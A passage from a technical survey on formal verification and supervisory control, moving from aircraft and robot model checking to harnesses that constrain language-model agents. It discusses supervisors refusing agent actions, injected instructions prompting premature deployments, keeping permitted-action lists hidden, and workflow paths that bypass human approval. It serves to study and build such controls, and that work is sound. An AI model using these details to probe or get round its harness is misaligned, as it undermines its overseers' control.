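The first attempts to check TCAS II often ran out of time or memory. SMV handled numbers so inefficiently that the team initially squeezed all altitudes into the range from 0 to 15. Different thresholds, such as 400 and 1,000 feet, could then become the same number, which made some results invalid. The team solved the problem by writing each number as separate bits, in an order that kept the decision diagrams small. With full precision, the number of states rose from roughly $10^{40}$ to $10^{65}$, but the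 running time and the size of the diagrams less than tripled. The size of the diagrams limits this kind of checking, and it depends more on how the parts of the system are connected than on the number of states.

Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998), in *Improving Efficiency of Symbolic Model Checking for State-Based System Requirements*, measured several further improvements on a slightly different TCAS II model. Together, the improvements cut the time for four checks from between 79 and 342 seconds to between 6 and 13 seconds. Two other checks, which had produced no result after an hour, now took 18 and 23 seconds. These times exclude preparing the transition relation, which took 41 seconds, up from 20. One of these two checks refuted a published claim that two particular states of Own-Aircraft are never active together. Comments in the requirements also stated that the two states can be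 active together.

The most effective way to speed up the checking of TCAS II used its simple pattern of events. SMV searches backwards from the forbidden states for an initial state. This search covers many combinations of transitions that can never happen together, because their events occur in different microsteps. Adding information about which events exclude each other generally made the search about ten times faster. Searching forwards from the initial states avoids the impossible combinations, but it produced such large diagrams that it did not finish within hours.

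SMV nevertheless searched forwards to construct counterexamples, so it could refute a property in minutes and then take hours to find a run that violated it. Storing the sets of states from the backward search cut the time to find such a run to seconds. Another improvement was to remove the parts of the model that could not affect the property being checked, which left between 142 and 171 of the 227 variables.

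The electrical model had fewer than half as many variables as TCAS II but was harder to check. Its events could occur together and its steps varied in length, so a backward search mixed states from different stages of different steps. Chan and colleagues added a counter that numbers the microsteps and makes every step equally long. The counter added variables, states and search rounds, but without it the checker could not settle any of the interesting properties within two hours. The team also had to store the transition relation as several small diagrams, grouped so that the checker could discard variables early. After they repaired the breaker's recovery, each check took less than 15 seconds, because the flaw had made the diagrams larger.

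### Robot modules that meet their deadlines only when alone

Engineers at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse build robot software from modules in a framework called GenoM. Each module has tasks that run at fixed intervals, and each task calls short pieces of code. The programmer declares the longest time each piece can run. Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues wrote a program that translates these modules into Fiacre, a formal modelling language (*Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, 2016). A compiler then turns the result into a time Petri net with data, which the TINA toolbox checks.

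They applied it to the navigation software of Mana, a wheeled robot on an RMP 400 base. Four modules control the wheels, read the laser scanner, build a map and plan the robot's movements. Four tasks run every 50 milliseconds and the planning task runs every 500. The programmers wanted each task to finish before it was due to run again.

When the team checked each module by itself, every task met its deadline, whatever requests the module received. The largest of these models had 10.9 million state classes (groups of states that share a marking and a set of timing constraints), and TINA built them in about 18 minutes. When the team checked all four modules together, every task except planning could miss its deadline. The modules exchange data through shared ports, and the separate models did not include the time a piece of code spends waiting while another uses the port it needs.

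Here the environment model allowed too little behaviour, so the proofs failed once the modules were connected. The TCAS II environment model had the opposite problem, allowing too much behaviour and producing false alarms. False alarms take engineers time to check, but a model that leaves out real behaviour can hide a fault.

The overruns are possible if the code takes as long as its programmers allow, but the check does not show how often they would occur. It did prove that no task waits forever. The team found that the wheel-control task would meet its deadline if it ran half as often, and left the programmer to decide whether the application needed that.

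TINA also showed that the task that drives the wheels ends within 72 milliseconds of a request to stop, and it found a counterexample for a limit of 71 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels about 14 centimetres in 72 milliseconds, before it begins to brake. A full cycle, from one position reading to the next by way of the scan, the map and a new speed, takes at most 1.274 seconds.

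When checking the four modules together, the team replaced the arbitrary requests with a single navigation scenario, so the results do not cover every order in which an operator might use the robot. The team also assumed that each task has its own processor core, which is possible on few robots.

### A drone with too few cores

Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Verification of Complex Robotic Systems on Resource-Constrained Platforms*, removed the assumption about cores. They modelled the flight controller of a hovering quadcopter, whose ten tasks share a four-core processor, and included the rule that decides which task runs next. They compared two rules. One runs tasks in the order they become ready, and the other gives priority to tasks expected to finish sooner, judged by how often they run. Under both rules, a task keeps its core until it finishes.

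| Cores | First come, first served | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | all deadlines met (7.3 million classes) | all deadlines met (6.2 million) |
| 3 | all deadlines met (10.5 million) | all deadlines met (8.0 million) |
| 2 | one task can miss its deadline (10.8 million) | all deadlines met (7.0 million) |
| 1 | every periodic task can miss its deadline | every periodic task can miss its deadline |

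With two cores and the first rule, a task that runs every 4 milliseconds can run before one that runs every millisecond, which then misses its deadline. The other rule prevents this. The Petri net of the flight software is the same in both cases, so a proof about deadlines applies only to a particular processor and scheduling rule. The result would be difficult to calculate by hand because the tasks also delay each other when they need the same data.

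Building the classes for two or more cores took between four and eight minutes. Larger robots often cannot be checked this way. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* cites the size and complexity of robot software as a reason to check GenoM modules while they run instead. A monitor can detect a violation in the current run but does not examine runs that have not happened.

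### A drone's mission in 49 million classes

The GenoM studies cover the software that operates a robot's sensors and motors. A higher-level program determines what the robot does next, and in many robots it uses a behaviour tree. The tree's leaves are actions, such as taking off, and conditions, such as whether the battery has enough charge. Each leaf returns success, failure or "running", and the nodes above it use the result to select the next leaf.

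In *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics*, Ingrand (2025) translates behavior trees into Fiacre so that TINA can check them as time Petri nets. Ingrand first reproduced some published examples. In one, a Mars rover has to fold its solar panels before a storm, and TINA found a state in which the storm arrives while the panels are still open. That model had 20,783 classes and took half a second to build.

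The tree for a drone that searches an area with a camera was much harder. It has only 38 nodes and two variables, for the battery and the flight level, but TINA found 49.2 million classes and 268 million transitions. Building them took 76 minutes on a machine with 256 GB of memory. Once they were available, TINA proved most of the drone's own safety properties almost at once:

- if the battery check finds a critical level, the tree calls the landing action;
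- if the battery is low, it sends the drone to the charging station;
- if the drone loses its position, the tree calls the landing action;
- if the camera search fails, the whole mission fails.

In a version of the model where every node takes one unit of time, the call to land provably comes within two units of the battery check. The proof doesn't cover the landing itself, because the model allows any action to succeed, fail or keep running, and leaves out wind, motors and the ground.

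TINA took four minutes to prove another property, that the drone never flies above 6 metres. The tree sets the search height to twice the flight level, which Ingrand had declared as a number from 0 to 3. The proof therefore confirms that the tree never commands a search height above 6 metres, but not that the drone keeps to the commanded height.

Ingrand also ran the mission from a version of the model and introduced faults in the battery level and the position check. The drone landed as expected. Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2023), in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*, had earlier run a drone's flight controller from its formal model in the same way. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *BehaVerify*, present a tool that translates behaviour trees into input for nuXmv, a descendant of SMV, and generates Python or Haskell code from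 the same description. They have deployed it on several autonomous robots.

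## How can a supervisor be computed that keeps the loop safe?

When a model checker finds a run that ends in a forbidden state, an engineer has to think of a repair and check the new design. Synthesis computes the repair from a model of the loop, a set of forbidden states and a list of the events that the harness can refuse. The result is a supervisor, a rule for which events to refuse in each state. If no supervisor can keep the loop safe, the computation proves this, and the design has to change.

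### What a supervisor can enforce

The theory dates from the 1980s, when Ramadge and Wonham asked in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* which behaviours a supervisor can bring about. After each event, their supervisor determines which controllable events to block. It cannot make an event happen or, unlike some shields for learned policies, replace one action with another.

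Let $L$ be the set of event sequences that the loop can produce without a supervisor, $U$ the set of uncontrollable events, and $K$ the set of sequences that the designers want to allow. Write $\overline{K}$ for all the sequences in $K$ together with all their beginnings. A supervisor can confine the loop to exactly these sequences only if

$$\overline{K}U \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

This means that if the loop has behaved as wanted so far and an uncontrollable event can come next, the sequence with that event added must also be wanted. A $K$ with this property is called controllable.

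The toy release agent whose human can withdraw an approval fails this test, because *withdraw* can follow the acceptable sequence *approve*, *execute*.

If $K$ is not controllable, the designers have to settle for a controllable part of it. Ramadge and Wonham show that a largest such part always exists, though it may be empty. For the toy agent, this part contains only the sequences without *execute*.

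### Removing states until nothing changes

Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, showed how to find the largest controllable part by repeated removal. If finite automata describe the loop and the requirement, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds. Gu and Zhu apply it to the markings of a Petri net. The designers specify the forbidden markings and the accepted end states, and the procedure runs as follows:

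1. Remove the forbidden markings.
2. Remove every marking from which an uncontrollable transition leads to a removed one. Repeat this until there are no more such markings.
3. Remove every marking from which the loop can no longer reach an accepted end state without passing through a removed marking.
4. Return to step 2, since the removals in step 3 may have exposed further markings. Stop when neither step removes anything.

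The supervisor permits a controllable transition only if it leads to a remaining marking. A supervisor is nonblocking if the supervised loop can always still reach an accepted end state. If the procedure has removed the initial marking, no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking. Without step 3, a supervisor that refuses every tool call would often pass.

The six-place release agent is a small example. It has a budget of three calls and already meets its safety requirements, so step 1 removes nothing. Its fault is the dead marking in which the human has approved a fourth call and the budget is empty. Suppose the designers accept any marking with the token in idle as an end state. The harness can refuse *execute*, and it can refuse *propose* by not passing the proposal to the reviewer, but it cannot refuse *approve*, *reject* or *finish*.

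Step 3 removes the dead marking, because the loop cannot get back to idle from there. In the next round, step 2 removes the marking with a token in proposed and an empty budget, because the human might approve the proposal. The marking one event earlier, with the token in idle and an empty budget, stays because only *propose* leads out of it and the harness can refuse that event. No other markings are removed, so 13 of the 15 are left. The supervisor only has to refuse new proposals when the budget is empty.

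### Why there is a most permissive supervisor

Many supervisors may be safe and nonblocking, but one of them permits everything the others permit. To see why, suppose one such supervisor keeps the loop inside a set $A$ of markings and another keeps it inside a set $B$. No uncontrollable transition leads out of $A$ or $B$, so none leads out of their union. Every marking in the union can still reach an end state by the same run as before. A supervisor that keeps the loop inside the union is therefore also safe and nonblocking.

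Combining all such sets gives the largest one, and the removal procedure never deletes any of its markings. The resulting supervisor is maximally permissive, because it refuses an event only when every safe and nonblocking supervisor that reaches the same marking must also refuse it. A harness that uses it therefore gives the agent as much freedom as the model and the requirements allow. Ramadge and Wonham call such a solution "minimally restrictive" and note that some extensions of their model, such as those with communication delays or simultaneous events, do not have one.

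Requirements on infinite runs may also have no maximally permissive supervisor, as *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) explains. Suppose an agent may run any number of tests but must eventually deploy. One supervisor could block every test after the tenth, which leaves deployment as the only option. Another could block every test after the eleventh, and so on. A supervisor that permitted everything these permit would never block a test, so the agent could test forever and never deploy.

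### Enforcing a limit with one extra place

The removal procedure needs a list of all the reachable markings. If the requirement is a limit on a weighted sum of tokens, there is a shortcut that needs only the incidence matrix $C$. Write the requirement as

$$LM \le b,$$

where $L$ is now a row of whole-number weights, $M$ is the marking and $b$ is the limit. Moody and colleagues add a place to the net whose tokens $m$ represent the unused part of the limit, so that $LM + m = b$. This equation has to be a place invariant, so the new place's row $c$ in the incidence matrix must satisfy $LC + c = 0$, which gives

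$$c = -LC, \qquad m_0 = b - LM_0.$$

The new row specifies the arcs of the monitor place, and $m_0$ is the number of tokens it starts with. If $m_0$ is negative, the loop's initial state already violates the limit. Otherwise the limit holds in every run, because a place can't hold fewer than zero tokens. *Petri Net Supervisors for DES with Uncontrollable and Unobservable Transitions* (Moody and Antsaklis, 2000) also shows that if the supervisor can observe and refuse every transition, the monitor place is maximally permissive, meaning it blocks a transition only when firing it would take the sum above $b$.

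Each limit needs its own monitor place, and a single matrix multiplication gives the arcs for all of them. The amount of computation depends on the size of the net and the number of limits, not on the number of markings.

A monitor place does not make the loop nonblocking, though. The budget place in the release agent is a monitor place that enforces the limit of three calls, but it also causes the fourth approval to get stuck. Gu and Zhu also warn that a budget may run out before the loop reaches an end state.

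### Repairing the six-place loop

The stuck approval suggests a second limit, that the agent should never hold more approvals than it has calls left (approved ≤ budget). Rewriting this as approved − budget ≤ 0 gives weights of 1 for approved and −1 for budget, with $b = 0$. The table shows the monitor place for this limit and for a stricter one.

| Limit | propose | reject | approve | execute | finish | Initial tokens |
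|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved ≤ budget | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| proposed + approved ≤ budget | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Enforcing approved ≤ budget would require each human approval to take a token from the monitor place, so that an empty place would block further approvals. This arc can be drawn like any other, but the harness cannot stop a person from saying yes. After the third call, the human could still approve a fourth proposal, and the net would no longer match what had happened.

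Moody and Antsaklis give a simple test for this problem. If $LC$ has no positive entry in the column of an uncontrollable transition, the monitor place never has to block that transition. The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, the limit approved ≤ 1 fails it because the entry for *approve* is positive, but the six-place loop never has more than one token in approved, so the monitor place would always have a token when the human approves.

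A limit that fails the test can often be replaced by a stricter one that passes. Moody and Antsaklis multiply the old weights by a positive whole number $r$ and add a row $R$ whose weighted sum $RM$ is never negative:

$$L' = R + rL, \qquad b' = r(b+1) - 1.$$

Any marking that satisfies $L'M \le b'$ also satisfies $rLM \le r(b+1) - 1$, so $LM$ is less than $b + 1$. Since $LM$ is a whole number, it is at most $b$. To repair the release agent, we take $r = 1$ and let $R$ have a single 1, in the entry for the place proposed. This gives the constraint proposed + approved ≤ budget.

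The new monitor place starts with three tokens, one for each call that no proposal has reserved yet. *Propose* takes a token to reserve a call, *reject* returns it, and no other transition is connected to the place. Because the agent has to reserve a call before it asks for approval, the call is certain to be available if the human approves the proposal.

After three calls the monitor place is empty and the token is back in idle. The loop stops there because *Propose* cannot fire. A search for deadlocks would still report this marking, but the designers have declared idle an accepted end state. The repaired loop has 13 reachable markings, exactly those that the removal procedure left, so in this case the stricter limit doesn't prevent the agent from doing anything it could safely have done.

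The same arcs work for ten agents that share 100 calls if the monitor place starts with 100 tokens, whereas the removal procedure would have to start with 28,171 markings. The limit is again as permissive as possible, because if the agents had more open proposals and approvals than calls left, the human could approve all the proposals, and at least one approval would never be used.

Other systems need the same kind of reservation. Moody, Antsaklis and Lemmon (1995), in *Automated Design of a Petri Net Feedback Controller*, control a cell in which a robot pulls a piston rod into an engine block, then fits a cap and bolts it down. They do not want to interrupt the robot once it starts pulling, so they treat the later transitions as uncontrollable. The limit on cap use must therefore take effect earlier. They transform it to cover the pulling as well, so the supervisor reserves a cap before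 the robot starts.

Finding the right limit can be harder when the loop must also be able to finish. In a standard example from Ramadge and Wonham, a cat and a mouse move through a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor closes doors so that they never meet. If the supervisor can close every door, Moody and colleagues need five monitor places, each limiting one room to one animal at a time. In a harder version, the cat can always pass between rooms 2 and 4. The mouse is then unsafe in either room while the cat is in the other, so the two rooms together may hold at most one animal.

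This is still not enough if both animals must be able to return home. If the mouse is in room 4 and the cat enters room 1, the mouse's only exit leads to the cat, and the cat would have to go on to room 2, from which it could reach the mouse. Neither can move, so the supervisor must allow at most one animal in total in rooms 1, 2 and 4. Moody and colleagues derive this limit by the same reasoning as the removal procedure, first considering events that the supervisor cannot stop and then states from which the system cannot finish.

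Linear limits cannot always describe the largest safe set. Moody and Antsaklis therefore also build supervisors that require the loop to satisfy at least one of several limits. They do not know whether this always gives the most permissive solution.

### The cost of computing a supervisor

If the model of the loop has $m$ states and the model of the requirement has $n$, Ramadge and Wonham's procedure ends after at most $mn$ rounds and takes time polynomial in $m$ and $n$. State explosion remains the difficulty, as in model checking.

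Computing a separate supervisor for each requirement can reduce the work. Ramadge and Wonham describe a small factory in which two machines put parts into a buffer and a third takes them out, and all three can break down. The requirements restrict the order of repairs and prevent the buffer from overflowing or being empty when the third machine needs a part. A single supervisor for all the requirements has 96 states and 302 transitions, but a few simple supervisors running side by side control the factory in exactly the same way.

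The supervisor that prevents overflow subtracts the number of machines at work from the number of empty slots. When the result is zero, it stops those machines from starting on another part. It must act before a machine starts because finishing is uncontrollable, so each machine in effect reserves a slot in advance, as the release agent reserves a call.

Supervisors that are each safe are also safe together, because they can only disable events. But they may block each other. If one supervisor requires the security scan to run before the tests and another requires the opposite order, the agent can do nothing, even though it could finish under either supervisor alone. Designers therefore have to check separately that the agent can still finish under the combined supervisors.

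Gu and Zhu compute their supervisor before the agent starts. While the agent runs, the harness looks up the current marking in a table of permitted transitions, which takes little time.

### When the supervisor misses events

So far the supervisor has had access to the loop's exact state. It lacks that access when the harness sends a deployment call and receives no reply. Sending the call again is safe if the first call was lost, but it deploys the release twice if the deployment went through and only the reply was lost. The harness has observed the same events in both cases, so it has to make the same decision.

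A requirement is observable if it never calls for different decisions about the same event after two histories that look the same to the supervisor. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the standard result that a supervisor can achieve exactly the wanted behaviour if and only if the requirement is both controllable and observable.

If the specification is not observable, there may be no most permissive safe supervisor. Suppose nobody may deploy a changed build, and the harness can give an agent write access to the build but cannot see whether the agent has changed it. The harness could refuse write access until the build has been deployed, or grant write access from the start and refuse deployment. Each choice is safe and permits something the other forbids, but permitting both early write access and deployment would let the agent change the build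 and then deploy it.

*On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that computing a supervisor is easy with dynamic programming if the supervisor sees every event, but intractable in general if it does not. Finding a supervisor with as few states as possible is intractable even if it sees every event.

A monitor place still works when the supervisor misses events, provided it doesn't depend on them. Moody and Antsaklis require the entry in $LC$ to be zero for every transition the supervisor cannot observe, so that no arc connects the monitor place to that transition. In the repaired release agent, the entries for *approve*, *execute* and *finish* are all zero. The monitor place would therefore work even if the harness could not detect when the human approved something, as long as it detected every proposal and every rejection.

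All these methods need a model of the loop. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2026) concerns the conditions under which a nonblocking supervisor can be designed without one, for example when a robot is in an unfamiliar environment.

### A release agent that could not safely deploy

Gu and Zhu apply the removal procedure to a fuller model of the release agent, with 20 places and 18 transitions. The agent can run the tests and the security scan in either order, and it requests a review only if the results are good. After getting approval, it starts a rollout, which puts the new software into production. An incident can freeze all releases at any time. The forbidden markings are those in which a release has gone live during a freeze. A run may end with a live release, a failed check, a rejected review or an aborted rollout.

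Gu and Zhu computed the supervisor for five versions of this design. In the first three, the supervisor can prevent a rollout from completing after it has started. They call this assumption optimistic because the deployment infrastructure completes a rollout without further action by the agent. The last two versions treat completion as uncontrollable.

| Version | Reachable markings | Safe | Safe and able to finish | Reached under the supervisor | Can deploy? |
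|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor can stop completion; no way to abort or end a freeze | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, with an abort and an end to freezes | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, but completion is uncontrollable | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Completion is uncontrollable, with a separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

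In the first version a freeze never ends, so once an incident occurs, the agent cannot use an approval it holds or finish a rollout it has started. Nothing unsafe has happened, but the run cannot end. Since an incident can follow any approval, the supervisor has to prevent all approvals. Adding an abort lets the agent end a rollout interrupted by a freeze, but does not remove an unused approval. The agent can deploy only if freezes can end.

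That success depends on the optimistic assumption. Once completion is uncontrollable, the procedure removes the following markings from the 30:

- the two forbidden ones;
- the two in which a rollout is under way, because an incident and then the completion of the rollout can follow without the supervisor being able to stop either;
- the two in which the agent holds an approval, because it can no longer start a rollout and so can never use the approval.

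The supervisor therefore has to refuse to start any rollout. No other safe supervisor can let this agent deploy either, because every safe supervisor has to avoid the markings in which a rollout is under way.

For these results, Gu and Zhu let the supervisor block the human's approval and the verdict on the tests and scan, which it could not do in reality. If these events are also uncontrollable, more markings must be removed. The marking in which the agent awaits review is removed because the human may approve. The agent then can't request a review, so the run can't finish after good test results, which the supervisor can't prevent. The removals continue back to the start of the task and leave only the six markings in which the run is already over, so no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking.

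Apart from the forbidden markings themselves, the first markings removed were those with a rollout under way, so the fault is that a started rollout goes live by itself. Gu and Zhu repair the design by splitting the rollout in two. The infrastructure first brings the release to a staging area, where it waits until the agent makes it live with a separate *publish* action, which the supervisor can refuse.

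With the extra step, 30 of the 32 reachable markings are safe, and the agent can finish from all of them. If an incident occurs while a release is staged, the release waits until the freeze ends. The only enabled transition the supervisor blocks is publishing during a freeze. This result still holds if human decisions and test results are uncontrollable. But it requires publishing to take effect at once, since a *publish* action that took ten minutes would bring back the original problem.

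Neither a better supervisor nor a better-behaved language model could have fixed the original design, because the agent makes no mistake in the dangerous sequence. The agent starts an approved rollout at a permitted time, and then an incident happens.

### When a refused agent tries again

A factory machine waits when the supervisor doesn't let it start, but a language-model agent receives the refusal as an error message and may propose another action or the same one again. Each attempt requires another call to the model, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu show that the most permissive supervisor, which refuses as little as possible in each state, can cause far more of these calls than a stricter one.

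The example has four places: start, room, goal and fault. From the start, the agent can go directly to the goal or enter the room. From the room, it can exit to the goal or commit the forbidden fault. Let $a$ be the probability that the agent at the start proposes to enter the room, and $b$ the probability that the agent in the room proposes the fault.

The most permissive supervisor lets the agent into the room, because being there is safe, and refuses only the fault. The first call always succeeds. With probability $a$ the agent is then in the room, where it needs $1/(1-b)$ calls on average before it proposes to exit. A stricter supervisor refuses to let the agent enter at all, so the agent needs $1/(1-a)$ calls on average before it proposes the direct route. The expected numbers of calls are therefore

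$$\text{most permissive: } 1 + \frac{a}{1-b}, \qquad \text{stricter: } \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

| $a$ (enter the room) | $b$ (commit the fault) | Most permissive | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 51 calls | 2 calls |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 calls | 100 calls |

The stricter supervisor has less overhead whenever $b$ is greater than $a$. As $b$ approaches 1, the most permissive supervisor's overhead becomes arbitrarily larger than the stricter one's. $b$ could approach 1 if the agent keeps reading a hidden instruction in the room to commit the fault.

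In practice a harness would cut the run off at some point, and the task would fail if the agent had not reached the goal by then. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.99$ and a limit of 20 calls, the agent fails in 41% of runs under the most permissive supervisor and in about one in a million under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu give a general rule for choosing which permitted actions to refuse. The harness needs an estimate of how likely the agent is to propose each action at each marking. From this it computes $J(M)$, the lowest expected number of further calls that any safe and nonblocking supervisor can achieve from marking $M$. If an action leads from $M$ to $M'$, the supervisor refuses it when

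$$J(M') > J(M),$$

that is, when the agent would be further from finishing after the action than before it. Among the supervisors with the lowest expected cost, this one permits the most.

The calculation assumes a stationary proposer, an agent whose proposals depend only on the current marking, so after a refusal it chooses again with the same probabilities. Real agents may learn from a refusal, repeat the refused call every time, or give up. The figures of 51 and 2 calls could therefore be far off for an actual model, and Gu and Zhu do not measure one.

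Safety does not depend on this assumption. The rule can only take permissions away from a supervisor that is already safe for every sequence of proposals, so a bad estimate leads to extra calls but never to a forbidden marking. For example, if the designers estimate the probabilities in the first row of the table but the true ones are in the second, they choose the stricter supervisor, which results in 100 calls instead of 2.

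The assumption also requires the harness to keep its list of permitted actions secret, because an agent that saw the list could choose from it. Publishing the list might help a cooperative agent avoid many refusals, but it would also let an attacker learn at once what they could otherwise learn only one refusal at a time.

In the release agent, the rule can determine the order of the tests and the scan. Suppose that after the tests, but before the scan, an injected instruction makes the agent propose a deployment with probability $h$. The harness refuses every such proposal because there is no approval, and each refusal uses up a call. Running the scan first prevents this, but enforcing that order means refusing any proposal to start with the tests.

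With Gu and Zhu's illustrative probabilities, putting the scan first is worthwhile if $h$ is above 43/60, or about 0.72. One monitor place is enough to enforce the order. The scan puts a token into it, and the tests can't start without that token. At $h = 0.98$, the premature proposals add an average of 24.4 refusals to each run under the most permissive supervisor, but only 1.2 with the scan first. If the agent is equally likely to make such proposals after either check, changing the order doesn't help.

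## How are these methods applied to language-model agents?

In most designs for language-model agents, the model proposes the next action and ordinary software checks it against an explicit diagram of the loop. If the diagram allows the action, the software carries it out and moves to the next state. Gu and Zhu's harness uses a Petri net for this, and other systems use a statechart or a plain graph of steps. An engineer can analyse the diagram before the agent runs, as long as the analysis assumes that the model could choose any available option at each step.

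Many developers already write such diagrams, though usually for convenience. Frameworks such as LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft's Agent Framework let a programmer build an agent as a workflow graph. Its nodes are steps (a call to a language model, a tool, a human approval), and its arrows show which steps can follow which. Where several arrows leave a step, a router picks one, often based on the model's answer. Office software of the 1990s worked in much the same way, except that employees made the decisions, and the theory for checking such workflows dates from that time.

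### Sound workflows

Woflan is a checker for office workflows whose development began in 1996. Verbeek, Basten and van der Aalst, in *Diagnosing Workflow Processes using Woflan*, describe how it translates a workflow into a Petri net with one place where a case starts and one where it ends. Every transition must lie on a path from the start to the end. Such a net is sound if it meets three conditions when it begins with a single token in the start place:

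- from every reachable marking, the case can still put a token in the end place;
- when a token reaches the end place, all other places are empty;
- every transition can fire in some run.

Their main example is an office that handles complaints. Registering a complaint starts two branches. In one, the office sends the complainant a form and waits until the form comes back or a deadline passes. In the other, an employee decides whether the complaint needs processing. Processing uses the returned form, and the office then checks the result and may process the complaint again. When both branches are done, the office archives the complaint.

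This can go wrong in three ways. If the complaint needs processing and the form never comes back, processing waits forever. If the check sends the complaint back, the second attempt also waits forever because the first has already used the form's token. And if the form comes back but the complaint needs no processing, the office archives the case with a token left over. A leftover token could do more harm in an agent, for instance if it represents an approval that a later task can use.

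Van der Aalst proved that a net is sound exactly when an extended version of it is live and bounded, which are two standard properties of Petri nets. The extended net has one extra transition, which takes the token from the end place and puts one into the start place. If a case can finish with a token left over, the next case starts with that token still there, and repeating the run adds another each time, so the extended net is unbounded. If a case can get stuck, the added transition can never fire again from that point, so the extended net is not live.

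An algorithm can decide whether a free-choice net is sound in polynomial time. Verbeek and colleagues observe that many workflow products allow only free-choice nets, because each choice happens inside a single step. An agent's router also makes each choice inside a single step.

When a net is unsound, Woflan also looks for the event that caused the problem. It divides the markings into those from which the case can no longer finish, those from which it can finish whatever happens next, and those from which both outcomes are possible. The cause is an event that leads from the third group to the first. When a supervisor is computed, the nonblocking step removes the markings in the first group.

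In one test, twenty groups of students each designed a travel-agency workflow with about 60 building blocks, and most designs contained several errors. In another, a designer at the software company Staffware planted seven errors in an industrial workflow with more than 100 building blocks. Woflan's developers, who did not know how many errors there were, found six.

Woflan assumes that choices are fair, so a process cannot stay forever in a loop that has an exit. Without this assumption, every loop would count as a possible failure. The assumption is reasonable for an employee who checks complaints, but less so for a language model that decides whether its own work is good enough.

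### The loop that never exits

*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a research agent with three steps as its running example. *Research* passes its findings to *analyse*, which passes its analysis to *verify*. The only arrow out of *verify* leads back to *analyse*. LangGraph compiles this program without an error because each step and each arrow is valid on its own. When the agent runs, it does the research once, then alternates between the other two steps, calling both agents again in every round, and never returns an answer. In the incident behind the example, a run that should have cost less than $50 cost $47,000.

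APSIS, the tool that Chen and colleagues built, finds this fault without running the agent. It reads the graph from the framework and works out which steps can reach which others. *Analyse* and *verify* can reach each other, so they form a component $C$. *Research* is not part of it, because no arrow leads back there. APSIS then applies a rule that, for components with more than one step, reads

$$\text{report}(C) \;\Leftarrow\; \text{component}(C),\; |C| > 1,\; \neg\,\text{bounded}(C).$$

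No arrow leads from either step to the end of the workflow, so the component is not bounded and APSIS reports it. Woflan would reject the same workflow before examining any markings, because none of its three steps is on a path to the end.

The workflow becomes sound if *verify* can lead either to *analyse* or to the end, depending on the model's verdict, because a favourable verdict is always possible. But if the model never gives one, the agent can still run up the same bill. The bound that APSIS accepts depends on the framework. Visual builders need a dedicated loop node, while in a dataflow framework an arrow out of the loop can be enough. Chen and colleagues point out that in a business process the designer writes the condition for leaving a loop, whereas an agent's loop may end only when the model produces a certain value, so the developer has to add a limit.

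In a Petri net, a monitor place with five tokens lets the agent go back to *analyse* at most five times, whatever the verdicts. The net also needs a transition for when the place is empty and the verdict is still unfavourable, such as one that hands the task to a human. Without this transition, the limit prevents an endless loop but leads to a dead marking instead.

### Bugs that the graph's shape does not show

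Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the issue trackers of 13 frameworks and classified 783 of them as workflow bugs. About a quarter of these bugs, such as endless loops, are visible in the structure of the workflow graph, while the rest depend on what the steps do.

NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit came with a sample workflow that divided a batch of work among parallel steps, each of which wrote a summary to a shared list. The programmer had not specified how to merge the summaries, so if two steps finished in the same round, one summary would overwrite the other or the run would abort. The sample worked on small batches, so a quick test would not reveal the problem.

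To catch such bugs, APSIS labels each step in the graph with information such as which inputs it requires, which shared data it writes and whether it is a human approval. It then applies twelve detectors made of if-then rules. APSIS uses neither Petri nets nor statecharts, but some of its rules check for violations of soundness, such as a step that waits for several inputs that can never all arrive.

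The researchers tested APSIS on 135 workflows with known bugs and on the corrected version of each.

| Method | Buggy workflows reported | Corrected workflows wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| The frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, a general code analyser, extended to read the graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models as judges | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

APSIS found half of the bugs using only the rules about the graph's shape. The labels accounted for another 46. Stronger language models have come out since the test, so the gap between language models and APSIS may be smaller now.

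Of the workflows that APSIS flagged as buggy, 91% had a bug. That share depends on how common bugs are, and half of the workflows in the test set had one. If only one in ten had a bug and the error rates stayed the same, slightly more than half of the flagged workflows would be buggy. Chen and colleagues also included only bugs that showed up in the static graph, so APSIS would find a smaller share of all agent failures than it did of the bugs in the test.

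Results from actively maintained projects are better evidence that the tool is useful. APSIS found 36 previously unknown bugs in 21 code repositories, and the maintainers fixed 33 of them and confirmed the other three. One of the bugs let an agent return its final revision without passing it to the reviewer. A clean result from APSIS means only that none of the known patterns matched, which doesn't prove that a workflow is safe. In the test, APSIS missed one in six buggy workflows.

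### Paths around the human

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) checks a different set of properties. It extracts a graph from programs written in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google's Agent Development Kit. It then checks that every end point is reachable, that every reachable step can reach an end point, and that no step other than an end point is a dead end. It also checks that the arrows out of a router are conditional, that each tool step names its tools, and that the workflow contains a human step.

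Agentproof has a stricter check for sensitive tools, because a graph can contain a human step and still have a path that bypasses it. The check deletes all the human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, there is a path that avoids the human, and Agentproof reports it.

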